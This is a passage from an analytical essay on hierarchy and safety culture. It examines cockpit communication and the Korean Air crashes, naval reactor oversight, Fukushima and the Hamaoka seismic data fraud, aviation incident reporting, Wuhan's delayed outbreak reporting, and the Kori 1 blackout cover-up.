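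Noort and colleagues conclude that accidents can't be explained simply by people failing to speak up, and that listening deserves more attention. Responses were favourable on average, but in 33 accidents the crew repeatedly ignored or dismissed concerns, and they listened to juniors less than to captains. Juniors raised fewer hazards where listening was worse, although listening accounted for only about 4% of the variation.

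The finding that nearly everyone spoke up is weaker than it looks, because the coding included captains' remarks and counted warnings that came far too late. On flight 173, for example, the first officer said "We can't make anything" when the engines were already failing. The sample also leaves out every flight on which someone spoke up early, the captain listened and nothing happened, so we can't use it to estimate how often speaking up works. The finding does suggest that crews lack early, clear warnings, since nearly everyone says something in the end.

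The results for CRM are mixed. Listening improved after the early 1980s, but the share of remarks that raised a hazard fell. Noort and colleagues suggest that people don't need to repeat their concerns when crews listen, which is plausible but untested. Both changes occurred mainly in airlines from countries with low power distance, where people are less accepting of unequal power. The training may suit those countries better, but airlines adopted it at different times and much else about flying changed as well.

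### Did Korean culture cause the crashes?

Malcolm Gladwell made the cultural explanation famous in *Outliers* (2008). He argued that Korean first officers were so deferential that they could only hint at danger, and gave flight 801 as an example. About eighteen minutes before the crash, its first officer asked, "don't you think it rains more? in this area, here?" Gladwell read this as a coded warning that the captain should not count on seeing the runway.

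The transcript gives that reading little support. The two men were discussing rain, and the captain had already said that he would want to fly around the weather. Right after the first officer's question, the captain told him to request a detour, which the controller approved. The silence that mattered came much later, when the plane went below 2,000 feet.

Critics of the cultural account point to other causes, and the investigation supplies plenty.

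The pilots' training was poor. In the standard simulator course for the 747, they flew 31 approaches, and 23 of them used a full landing system on the same Seoul runway. Whenever an exercise used distance from a beacon, the beacon was at the airport. No one practised flying past a beacon to reach the runway, as the Guam approach required. Instructors could not vary the exercises, and the final check used approaches that the pilots had already rehearsed. A first officer with this training could easily have mistaken the distance to the beacon for the distance to the runway, and the captain's descent would then have looked fine.

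The captain had also been awake for eleven hours, it was after midnight in Seoul, and the NTSB concluded that fatigue had degraded his performance.

Guam had a system that should have warned controllers when a plane flew too low, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had deliberately restricted it. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300* gives concern about the system's reliability as the reason. If the system had worked as first intended, it would have sounded 64 seconds before impact, which the NTSB judged long enough for controllers to alert the crew.

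None of this rules out culture as a factor, because a bold first officer is most useful when the captain is tired and badly trained. Comparing airlines is a better test. The table combines loss rates from the NTSB's report with the power distance index of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. It counts planes destroyed or too costly to repair in the ten years to the end of 1998, excluding losses from deliberate violence.

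| Airline | Country's power distance score | Planes lost | Losses per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five large US airlines combined | 40 | 13 | 0.32 |
| All Nippon Airways | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan Airlines | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| China Airlines (Taiwan) | 58 | 5 | 11.74 |
| Korean Air | 60 | 6 | 4.79 |
| Asiana Airlines (South Korea) | 60 | 1 | 1.74 |
| Singapore Airlines | 74 | 1 | 1.67 |

Korean Air lost planes at about fifteen times the rate of the US airlines, but national power distance clearly did not make crashes inevitable. At Korean Air's rate, the two Japanese airlines would have lost about seventeen planes between them. They lost none, although Japan scores only six points lower than South Korea on power distance. Singapore scores much higher than either country, and its airline also did better than Korean Air. The comparison with Singapore and Asiana is weak, because each airline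 would have had only about three losses at Korean Air's rate, and chance could explain why they had one. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the Japanese record.

Power distance may still affect what people say. In Noort's transcripts, when an airline's home country scored 50 points higher on power distance, the odds that a junior's remark raised a hazard were about a third lower, while the odds for a captain's remark were about a third higher. Captains at airlines from high-scoring countries were not noticeably worse at listening to juniors who spoke up, which suggests that juniors held back for other reasons. The scores describe countries, not individual pilots, and some airlines employ many foreigners. The transcripts are still more direct evidence than accident rates because they record what crews said.

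Deference probably did harm at Korean Air, but Guam is a poor example of it. A better one is the December 1999 crash of one of the airline's cargo 747s after take-off from Stansted, England. The captain's instrument did not show that the plane was banking to the left. An alarm sounded, and the flight engineer called out a warning about the bank. The first officer, who had his own instrument, said nothing, and all four people on board died. British investigators recommended, among other things, that the airline adapt its imported training to Korean culture. Even in this case, a broken instrument and a faulty repair started the sequence of events.

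### Korean Air's reforms and later record

Flight 801 was one of a series of Korean Air accidents. Three of the airline's passenger jets ran off runways in South Korea between August 1998 and March 1999, and one of its cargo planes crashed in Shanghai in April 1999, killing the crew of three and, by later counts, at least five people on the ground. Delta Air Lines, Air Canada and Air France then suspended their agreements to sell seats on Korean Air flights.

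Korean Air did much more than teach first officers to be bolder. It varied its simulator exercises and hired an outside company, FlightSafetyBoeing, to run the training. It raised the minimum experience for promotion to captain from 3,000 hours and three years with the company to 4,000 hours and five years, and stopped counting military flying towards it. It rewrote its manuals and barred night landings at some airports in bad conditions. It planned a confidential system for pilots to report errors, and replaced its CRM course with one from Delta. In 2000 it hired a former Delta executive, David Greenberg, to run its flight operations.

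Oversight changed too. At the time of the Guam crash, the South Korean regulator had two inspectors for flight operations at Korean Air, who also covered Asiana. Neither was qualified on any type of plane Korean Air flew. The regulator later hired more inspectors and assigned some with experience of the 747.

Nobody died in a Korean Air crash in the two decades after Stansted. One of the airline's Airbus A330s did run off the runway at Cebu in the Philippines in October 2022, but everyone survived.

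This turnaround is the best evidence against cultural fatalism, because the airline became far safer within a few years, too little time for South Korean culture to have changed fundamentally. Gladwell credits much of the change to Greenberg's insistence on English in the cockpit, which freed pilots from Korean forms of address that mark rank. That may have helped, but the airline changed its training, promotions, management and manuals at about the same time, under a stronger regulator, so we can't tell from its record how much of the improvement was due to English or to CRM.

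### Air traffic control and the Himalayas

Power distance also matters outside the cockpit. In Tear and Reader's air traffic survey, the views of safety held by controllers and administrative staff diverged further from managers' where power distance was greater. So in the most hierarchical countries, the people with the authority to fix a problem are also the most likely to have a more favourable view of safety than the people who see the problem first. However, the survey measured opinions and did not record who challenged whom.

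Mountaineering is one of the few fields where researchers have measured both the benefits and the harms of hierarchy. In *Hierarchical cultural values predict success and fatality in high-stakes teams*, Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky (2015) examined 5,104 Himalayan expeditions with 30,625 climbers from 56 countries. Expeditions from countries with more hierarchical values got more climbers to the summit, but more of their climbers also died. The pattern appeared in group expeditions but not among solo climbers, as one would expect if it comes from how people deal with each other. If climbers from those countries were simply more reckless, the pattern should have appeared among solo climbers too.

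To explore what might explain the pattern, the researchers asked expert climbers from 27 countries what they would expect of a team with a hierarchical culture. The climbers expected better coordination, but less psychological safety and less sharing of information. Both effects make sense on a mountain, where a team that follows orders wastes less time and energy on the way up, but its leader may be the last to hear when the weather turns or a climber falls ill. These are expectations, and nobody recorded what expedition members said to each other at altitude.

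Roberto (2015) argues that a climb should count as a success only if the climbers get back down, since many die on the descent. This is a fair criticism of the word "success", but it doesn't change the finding that hierarchical teams were better at reaching the goal they had set themselves and worse at keeping everyone alive.

In INSEAD's account of the study, Anicich says that teams should use hierarchy to coordinate while encouraging input from all levels. Swaab says that leaders need to set clear norms for doing so, because hierarchical values are hard to change. Procedures can also help. Some surgical teams put a nurse in charge of the checklist, which makes questioning the surgeon part of the nurse's job.

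## A questioning attitude in organisations built on obedience

The US Navy also treats questioning superiors as part of the job for the crews who run its nuclear reactors. Its sailors can go to prison for disobeying a lawful order, yet the navy expects a young reactor operator to contradict an officer who is about to make a mistake.

NASA sent a team to study how the navy does this, and finished its report a few months after losing the space shuttle Columbia (NASA, 2003). By then the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, had run its reactors for a combined 5,400 years without a reactor accident.

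That record is good, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Civil power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by March 2011, with three famous accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, 5,400 reactor-years would produce about one accident on average, and none about a third of the time by luck alone. Naval reactors are also smaller than those in power stations. How the programme works is better evidence than its record.

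### How the nuclear navy combines obedience and questioning

Naval reactor crews have to obey written procedures as well as people. Admiral Frank Bowman, who directed the programme in 2003, wrote that crews must follow a procedure strictly, or stop and rework the job if conditions don't match it. An operator who halts a job because a reading looks wrong is therefore following orders. The shift at Chernobyl, by contrast, went ahead with the test even though the power was too low.

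The navy chooses its nuclear officers with unusual care. At least two senior engineers interview each applicant, and then the director, a four-star admiral, interviews each one in person and makes the decision. Operators train for more than a year before they qualify. On most ships they then take written exams at least monthly, and they must requalify every two years.

All this training gives junior staff grounds for disagreeing. The flight attendant at Dryden kept quiet about the ice partly because she assumed the pilots knew better. A reactor operator who has studied the physics is more likely to recognise a superior's mistake and has less reason to fear looking stupid.

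Sailors call the duty to correct a colleague of any rank "forceful backup". On shore, engineers have to put their disagreements in writing. An engineer who drafts a decision sends it to every specialist whose field it affects, and a pink copy goes to the director at the same time. Each specialist must agree before the decision goes out. If they can't settle a dispute, those who object write a dissent, and the director hears the arguments and decides. The programme's two laboratories must send in their recommendations without first asking headquarters for its agreement, which makes it harder to tell the boss what he wants to hear. Bowman said he was uncomfortable when he heard no differing opinions on an important decision.

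Information about a ship's reactor also reaches the director without passing through the ship's captain. A board of four to seven people, including one or two former captains, examines each crew every year and reports in parallel to the command above the ship and to Naval Reactors. In shipyards, the programme's own staff visit unannounced on any of the three daily shifts and can stop an unsafe operation. Captains also write to the director every quarter, or every month while their ship is in maintenance.

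The director serves for eight years, the longest fixed term in the US military. Hyman Rickover, who founded the programme, ran it for 34 years. A director who serves that long will probably still be in office when a shortcut taken today causes trouble. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, the law also gives the programme total responsibility for naval reactors, from research to disposal. Fleet commanders decide where a nuclear ship sails, but they don't set the standards for its reactor. The programme manages the budget and schedule for its own reactor work. It pays its main contractors a fixed fee with no bonuses, whereas Soviet plants paid bonuses for output.

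Most of this information comes from the navy. A Naval Reactors official helped to verify NASA's description, and most of the programme's technical requirements are classified. Some independent support comes from the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In the early 1990s it spent 14 months examining the programme's laboratories and land-based reactors, with full access to staff and records. It read more than 1,700 reports of operating problems, most of them trivial, and found no significant deficiencies. But neither the GAO nor NASA counted how often junior sailors at sea contradict an officer.

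### Aircraft carriers and the movement of authority

Planes on an aircraft carrier take off and land within a minute or so of each other, on a crowded deck full of fuel and weapons. In the 1980s a group from the University of California, Berkeley, went to sea with carrier crews to find out why accidents were so rare. The researchers called such ships high-reliability organisations, meaning ones that run a hazardous operation for long periods with very few serious accidents.

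*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, 1987) describes a strict hierarchy that changes when the pace picks up. In quiet periods, orders go down the ranks and reports go up. During busy flying, whoever knows most about a problem makes the decisions, and a petty officer may direct a lieutenant. In some emergencies the crew switch to roles they have rehearsed. When the pace slows, they return to the ordinary ranks. This is very close to what Reason later called a flexible culture.

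Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck can suspend flight operations without asking anyone, and must do so if he sees a danger. His superiors may review the decision afterwards, but they don't punish him for being wrong. In one case, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. His superiors sent the planes in the air to bases on shore until the crew found the tool. The next day they held a ceremony to commend him.

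The Berkeley group chose organisations with a reputation for reliability and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed. Their work can therefore show that strict ranks and a junior's right to stop work coexist, but not how many accidents that right prevents. The US forces that handled nuclear weapons were just as disciplined, but Scott Sagan found in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that they had a long series of close calls, which those in charge had often played down.

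### Where the US Navy fell short

In 2014 the navy discovered that sailors at its reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina, had been sharing answers to an exam for instructors. Admiral John Richardson, then the programme's director, told the Associated Press that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years. The navy implicated 78 sailors and decided to expel at least 34. This is a serious failure, because the system relies on exams to prove that operators know their reactor, and years of inspections had missed the cheating. The navy learned of it because a sailor who had been offered the answers reported it. In 2007 the navy had also found that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped checks of the reactor's water chemistry and falsified the records.

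The navy's worst recent failures happened outside its nuclear programme. In June 2017 the destroyer Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. Two months later the destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten. The navy concluded that both collisions were avoidable. On the Fitzgerald, the officer in charge of the bridge did not call the captain when standing orders required it, and the watch teams failed to share what they knew. The GAO found that 37% of the warfare certifications held by cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June 2017.

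Both destroyers ran on gas turbines, so Naval Reactors had no authority over them. Their crews had the same ranks and military law as nuclear crews, and largely the same national culture, but no outside technical authority could keep their ships in port until they were ready. The comparison is rough, since steering through busy shipping lanes is a different job from running a reactor, but it suggests that the institutions around a crew matter more than how strictly the crew obeys.

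Nuclear training does not seem to carry over automatically to other work. In 2021 the submarine Connecticut hit an underwater mountain in the South China Sea, although most of its officers had trained on reactors. The navy judged the accident preventable and removed the captain.

The submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with all 129 people aboard. NAVSEA, the command responsible for building and maintaining the navy's ships, attributes the loss to a series of malfunctions that probably included a burst seawater pipe. The reactor probably shut down, which would have left the crew without the power to drive the submarine to the surface. The navy then created a separate safety programme for submarine hulls and seawater systems. So the nuclear navy's record of no reactor accidents is true, but it does not mean the navy has had no disasters.

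### Fukushima and the belief that the plants were safe

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and a tsunami then flooded its emergency generators. Three reactor cores melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), a major factor in the disaster was a widespread assumption in Japan that such an accident was unthinkable. Plant operators accepted the assumption, and neither regulators nor the government challenged it.

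*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) helps explain why the belief lasted. The Diet, Japan's parliament, had set up the commission, which interviewed 1,167 people and could demand documents. The commission found that regulators were reluctant to write new rules because they had committed themselves so firmly to the claim that the plants were safe. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), feared that new rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. Both therefore had an incentive not to ask what could go wrong. Kingston's *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis* (2012) quotes Haruki Madarame, who chaired Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, telling the Diet that "we wasted our time coming up with excuses" for not meeting rising global standards.

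By 2006 both TEPCO and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew that a tsunami reaching the plant's main buildings, about 10 metres above the sea, could cut off all power. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that one could reach 15.7 metres. Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division, chose to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the calculation method further before the company built any defences. TEPCO gave NISA the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before a 13.1-metre tsunami hit the plant.

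A Tokyo court acquitted Muto and two other executives of criminal negligence in 2019. The judges thought the forecast behind the calculation was too unreliable to oblige the executives to shut the plant. That is a defensible view of the criminal law, but people with a questioning attitude should do more than the law requires. TEPCO could have moved generators to higher ground while it waited for the engineers' society.

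NISA did not press the company. It belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as the Soviet regulator had once belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. When NISA told operators that they did not have to prepare for a long loss of all power, it asked them to write the justification themselves. The National Diet's commission had to use its legal powers to get evidence of this.

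Japan held four major investigations into the Fukushima accident. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013) compares them and finds that they largely agreed about poor preparation, weak regulation and the lack of a safety culture, although TEPCO's own inquiry differed on some points. Their main technical dispute was whether the earthquake had damaged vital equipment before the tsunami arrived, which only the Diet's commission thought a serious possibility.

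### Did obedience cause the accident?

The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, explained the accident differently in his introduction to the English summary, calling it a disaster "Made in Japan" and tracing its fundamental causes to "our reflexive obedience; our reluctance to question authority" and other conventions of Japanese culture. He wrote that other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have produced the same result.

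Katz (2012), in *Telling foreigners Japanese culture caused Fukushima*, pointed out that the Japanese version of the Fukushima investigation report blamed collusion between the regulators and TEPCO, not Japanese culture. Katz, a journalist who covered Japan's economy, argued that the disaster came from specific, correctable errors. TEPCO had estimated that sea barriers and other reinforcements would cost 80 billion yen, about $1 billion, and then took only limited steps.

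In *Stop blaming Fukushima on Japan's culture*, the political scientist Gerald Curtis (2012) called the appeal to culture "the ultimate cop-out". He argued that if culture explains what people do, nobody has to take responsibility. He also noted that the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, had disobeyed an order not to cool the reactors with seawater, and that the commission's members, who were attacking authority, were themselves Japanese.

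Curtis's examples don't settle the matter. Kasza (2012) objected, on the mailing list where Katz had posted, that one person who breaks a cultural stereotype is weak evidence about a whole society. There is also some evidence that appeals to culture silenced people in Japan's nuclear industry. Clark recalls suggesting to a committee that it encourage whistleblowers, sometimes with money. The acting chairman replied that rewarding disloyalty to one's organisation was "quite contrary to Japanese culture". In that exchange, though, a powerful person gave culture as his reason for a decision he could have made differently.

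A better test is to compare TEPCO with another Japanese company on the same coast. Tohoku Electric built its Onagawa plant well above the height of the tsunami it expected, and kept studying the danger. According to Reiman and Rollenhagen, it raised its estimate to 9.1 metres in 1987 and 13.6 metres in 2002, and made improvements each time. They credit much of this caution to Yanosuke Hirai, a vice-president who insisted on strong protection before construction began. The Diet's commission, however, called it a "lucky coincidence" that Onagawa had escaped a major accident. Even so, Tohoku Electric acted on higher estimates, while TEPCO sent them away for further study. National culture can't explain that difference, although it may have made silence easier inside TEPCO, so I think Curtis is mostly right.

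### Hamaoka: what changed after 2011

In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which sits outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power, and tightened its safety rules. A scandal at the Hamaoka plant, where Japan expects a huge earthquake, is a test of how far these reforms changed behaviour.

Chubu Electric, which owns the plant, applied in 2014 and 2015 for reviews that would let it restart two reactors. It had to estimate the strongest shaking the reactors might face. The company told the NRA that it had generated twenty simulated earthquakes at random and used the one closest to the average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that employees had actually picked the simulation they wanted first, then chosen nineteen others to make it look average.

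This is hard to catch. Suppose honestly selected simulations would average 1,000 units of shaking, but an engineer wants 800. He picks a simulation that gives 800, then searches for nineteen others that average about the same. His choice is then the closest to the average of the twenty, so a regulator who sees only those twenty will find nothing wrong. In one real case, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a contractor selected from more than 1,000 data points, and sometimes from nearly 30,000.

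A committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 assessments it examined. It concluded that the falsification had begun by about 2012 and that staff had felt pressure from senior management over delays to the restart, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Senior management had dismissed concerns that whistleblowers raised in 2019 and 2021.

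The new regulator broadly approved the company's estimate in 2023 and learned of the fraud only through an outside tip in February 2025. Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) reports that the company kept falsifying data after officials began questioning it that May. Kamisawa's *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (2026) criticises the NRA for failing to check the supporting data. Kamisawa writes for an anti-nuclear group, but the criticism is fair. Chubu says it adopted the more blatant method after the NRA asked it in 2018 to assume a more dangerous fault, so making a stricter demand without checking the answer may have led to more fraud.

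This time, Chubu withdrew its applications and its president and chairman resigned once the fraud was public, without an accident happening first. The company also planned to book a special loss of 380 billion yen, according to *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026). Hamaoka is only one plant, so it can't show how common such fraud is among the 15 reactors that Japan has restarted. It is also poor evidence that reflexive obedience is the main problem, because people inside the company spoke up twice and their superiors would not listen.

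### What the navy had and TEPCO lacked

The navy had several arrangements that made questions hard to ignore, not just a greater tolerance for disagreement. TEPCO and its regulator had almost none of these arrangements before 2011.

| Condition | US naval reactors | TEPCO before March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Power over the schedule | Staff from outside the shipyard can stop an unsafe job. | TEPCO postponed its earthquake safety review from 2009 to 2016, and NISA let it. |
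| Knowledge among overseers | Most shipyard overseers have operated naval reactors. | NISA lacked expertise and let operators design their own measures against severe accidents. |
| Written objections | A dissent goes to the director with its reasons. | NISA kept no records of its instructions to reconsider the plant's tsunami defences. |
| Lessons from outside | By May 2003 staff had held a seminar on the Challenger shuttle disaster 143 times. | NISA did not pass on US measures, adopted after the September 2001 attacks, that might have prevented the accident. |
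| Preparation for the worst | Crews practise for accidents, and outside examiners watch them. | The emergency manual assumed that the instruments would still work, and some of its diagrams were missing. |

The difference in formal independence is less clear than it first appears. Naval Reactors develops and oversees its own reactors, which resembles the arrangement that failed in Japan. The independent US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews the safety analyses for new naval designs, but the programme relies mainly on its own staff. Japan's new regulator had more formal independence, yet Chubu still deceived it for years. Overseers seem to need enough knowledge to recognise a bad answer, access to the raw evidence, and the power to stop work.

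The navy also has advantages that no electricity company could copy. It has no shareholders, it can choose its recruits and order them to study, and Congress pays for the extra engineers. TEPCO would have had to pay for its own sea barriers, and it lost money every month that a reactor stood idle.

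## Reporting incidents where bad news is punished

Incident reporting means recording failures and near misses and passing them to people who can learn from them. It depends on workers volunteering news that could hurt them, since reporting a fault may shut down a reactor and embarrass the superior who decides on promotions. US aviation has run such a system successfully for fifty years. China's hospitals and a South Korean nuclear plant also had clear reporting rules, but the people in charge bypassed them at critical moments.

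### How US pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 TWA flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake, narrowly missed the same mountain and told their company. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* reports that United quickly warned its own crews but TWA's crews heard nothing. NASA (2021) notes that no mechanism existed for sharing the information with other airlines. Nobody was trying to hide it, unlike in the Soviet Union, where secrecy had kept reactor operators equally ignorant of faults at other plants.

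The FAA set up a reporting programme in April 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so anyone who reported a mistake was giving evidence to the agency that could punish them. The pilots' union said the reports could not go to the FAA and suggested NASA, which has no power over licences. James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator, also fought within the bureaucracy for strong immunity for people who reported. In April 1976 the two agencies started the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs.

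The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, flight attendants or anyone else can report incidents to NASA on a form. The sender's name and contact details go on a separate strip, which NASA's analysts can use to ask questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the sender without keeping a copy. The analysts also delete anything else in the report that could identify the sender or others involved.

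The strip that NASA returns to the pilot is a receipt. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, the pilot can show the strip to prove that he reported it, so NASA never has to tell anyone who wrote which report.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports or use them to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. It also offers limited immunity to people it catches by other means. It may still find that they broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licences if they meet four conditions:

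- They broke the rule inadvertently.
- The case involves no crime or accident, and does not show that they lack the competence or qualifications for the job.
- The FAA has not found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- They sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents without removing the names, so its reporting system protects people who report near misses and minor violations but not people who have crashed.

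When a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the names and promptly alerts the FAA and others who need to know. It also regularly publishes findings for the whole industry. Under these rules, a warning that didn't name the crew could have reached TWA's pilots within weeks of United's near miss. The FAA pays for most of the reporting system, but NASA funds the director's post to protect the system's independence, according to NASA (2016).

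By May 2017 the system had received more than 1.3 million reports, or over 30,000 a year (NASA, 2017). The FAA's own programme had received none, which is strong evidence that its design kept people from reporting. Dow's push for stronger immunity came at about the same time as the change of recipient, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The total also doesn't show how many accidents the system has prevented. More reports may only mean that people are more willing to report, as with the nurses in Amy Edmondson's hospital study.

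### Where just culture draws the line

James Reason's concept of a just culture separates honest mistakes from recklessness. The FAA puts this idea into practice by granting immunity to pilots who report violations in time, but its test is whether the violation was intentional. A pilot can avoid a penalty for mishearing an instruction and climbing to 11,000 feet instead of 10,000, but not for knowingly descending below the minimum height to avoid diverting to another airport.

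Many cases are harder to judge. Suppose a mechanic skips a check because the shift is short of staff and everyone else skips it too. The mechanic acted deliberately, but few people would call that reckless. James Reason suggested asking whether a colleague with the same training might well have done the same. If so, punishing one mechanic will do little to fix the problem. The FAA's rule is stricter and gives the mechanic no immunity.

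The mechanic can still report the skipped check safely, because the promise not to use reports also covers deliberate violations, as long as they are not crimes and did not lead to an accident. This is sensible because managers need to know about shortcuts that have become normal, and the people taking them lose nothing by reporting them to NASA.

It also matters who decides whether an act should be punished. The FAA considers ten factors when it chooses a punishment, including the violator's experience and attitude and how much danger he should have foreseen, which leaves a lot to judgement. Inside a company, the person judging is often a manager who could be blamed himself, because an honest report about skipped checks also reveals who left the shift short of staff.

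### How Wuhan bypassed China's disease-reporting system

SARS, an infectious lung disease, killed hundreds of people in 2002 and 2003. Local leaders in China were reluctant to share bad news, which delayed the national response. In 2004 China therefore introduced a computer system meant to keep local politics out of disease reporting. Hospitals entered patients' details, and health officials in Beijing could see them within hours. *Centralization vs Decentralization in Covid-19 responses*, by Lv, Luo and Duckett, describes this as an attempt to centralise the early reporting of infectious disease.

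The designers had planned for unfamiliar diseases too. When a patient did not respond to the usual treatment, doctors could log the case as "pneumonia of unknown etiology" (unknown cause). A 2020 New York Times investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, describes how seriously officials took the system. It had helped with outbreaks of bird flu, and in November 2019 it probably helped the national disease control centre warn the public about pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases. In July 2019 more than 8,200 officials had joined an online drill about a feverish traveller arriving from abroad. Gao Fu, the centre's director, said that viruses like SARS could emerge at any time but "there'll never be another Sars incident".

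Although the computer system bypassed local officials, the people entering the data still answered to them. Over the years hospitals had come to defer to local health authorities about troublesome infections, apparently to avoid embarrassing local leaders. The political scientist Dali Yang writes in a conference paper, *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (2026), that local disease control centres also reported in practice to their own local governments. The national centre was only a technical body under the National Health Commission. According to Echowall, the commission was legally responsible for releasing information about infectious diseases.

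In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan began to see patients with a severe pneumonia that did not respond to the usual medicines. Many had links to the Huanan seafood market. One doctor, Zhang Jixian, grew worried that the disease was spreading between people. Her hospital told the district disease control centre, and on 29 December she alerted the local health authorities a second time, according to Huang. By 30 December the city's disease control offices had counted 25 cases, but nobody entered the first cases into the national system until 3 January.

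Officials in Beijing learned of the outbreak through a leak. On 30 December, two urgent directives from Wuhan's health commission to the city's hospitals appeared online, and doctors were warning colleagues in private chat groups. Gao saw the information online and raised the alarm. The first team of experts reached Wuhan the next morning. That day, Wuhan made its first public announcement and the government informed the World Health Organization. Officials reprimanded doctors who had passed on warnings, including Li Wenliang and Ai Fen.

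Reporting became harder even after Beijing got involved. On 3 January a district official told a hospital doctor to report cases only after superiors had given notice. From the same day, the city's health commission counted patients as part of the outbreak only if they had been to the market or in close contact with a patient who had. This left out people who had caught the virus elsewhere, whose cases would have been the best evidence that it was spreading through the city. For most of the first half of January, officials reported no new confirmed infections. They then announced 4 on 18 January, 17 the next day and 136 the day after. The government locked down Wuhan on 23 January.

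Local authorities give a different account. They say their disease control centres informed the national centre in good time at the end of December, and in February 2020 Hubei gave Zhang a merit award, as Good Authority reports. In its announcements, however, the national centre pointedly avoided saying that Wuhan had notified it, and said only that it had "learned of" the outbreak.

The South China Morning Post's *China’s post-Sars reporting system may explain long delays* gives a more innocent explanation from medical specialists, who suggested that the strict testing rules China adopted after SARS slowed the confirmation of cases. Those rules may account for some of the delay in January, but they can't explain the delay in December, because doctors could report a pneumonia of unknown cause without first identifying a virus.

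Officials feared their superiors, but they also misjudged the outbreak. Yang points out that by the turn of the year they had several genetic sequences of the virus and decided to close the market, so they were not ignoring the disease. They focused too much on animals at the market and too little on the possibility that people were infecting each other. Wuhan's leaders seem to have expected the outbreak to fade, as outbreaks of bird flu had. The two explanations fit together, because an official who thinks a problem will go away by itself has little reason to upset his superiors about it.

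The delay probably caused many deaths. One study cited by the New York Times estimated that acting a week earlier, in mid-January, could have cut infections by two thirds. Beijing dismissed two health officials and the Communist Party secretaries of Hubei and Wuhan, but only after the outbreak was out of control, whereas doctors got into trouble almost as soon as they spoke up.

### Twelve minutes without power at Kori 1

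The publicly owned company Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power ran Kori 1, South Korea's oldest nuclear reactor. On the evening of 9 February 2012, the reactor was already shut down for refuelling and maintenance, but its fuel still needed cooling. Only one of its three connections to the grid was in use, and one of its two main emergency diesel generators was out of service. A worker cut the last connection by mistake during a test. The other generator should have started automatically, but a faulty air valve kept it from starting. Staff reconnected the plant to the grid after 12 minutes, according to World Nuclear News' *Safety culture questions after loss of power at Kori 1*.

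The reactor went without cooling for 19 minutes, and the hottest coolant rose from 37°C to 58.3°C, according to the event report in the Laka Foundation's *Loss of shutdown cooling due to station blackout during refueling outage*. No radioactive material escaped, so this was a near miss that other plants could have learned from.

The law required the plant to report the blackout immediately, but the manager decided not to and deleted the records. South Korea's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission (NSSC), found that he had felt pressure to keep a spotless record because Kori 1 had recently become the first reactor in the country to have its licence extended. Nakano's *Korean nuclear plant systematically covered up power glitch* reported that he was also due to move to the company's head office. According to the researcher Philip Andrews-Speed, quoted in Nuclear Monitor's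 *Nuclear corruption and the partial reform of South Korea’s nuclear mafia* (2020), the manager justified his decision by saying he feared that the public would lose confidence and that the plant would lose credibility with the company's management.

Plant staff also broke the rules by not restoring the emergency generators immediately, and the next day they started moving fuel without a working one. The IAEA (2012) reported that a team of outside experts criticised both decisions. A regulator who knew about the blackout would probably have stopped the fuel movement.

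An official from the regulator was stationed at the plant but knew nothing about the blackout for more than a month. The plant's internal oversight missed it too. The blackout came to light by chance, when a member of Busan's city assembly heard about it in a restaurant conversation and began to ask questions. The company reported it on 12 March, and investigators arrived the next day.

The cover-up had far worse consequences than the blackout itself. The company dismissed the manager, and its chief also stepped down, according to World Nuclear News' *Kim resigns over Kori*. In May prosecutors charged five engineers, according to Nuclear Monitor (2019). World Nuclear News' *Power shortage prompts Kori 1 restart* explains that even after the regulator approved a restart, the government kept the reactor idle for more than a month longer because local residents were worried. Reporting the blackout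 on 9 February would have been embarrassing but much less damaging, though the manager had reason that night to think that nobody would find out.

### The price of reporting and the price of hiding

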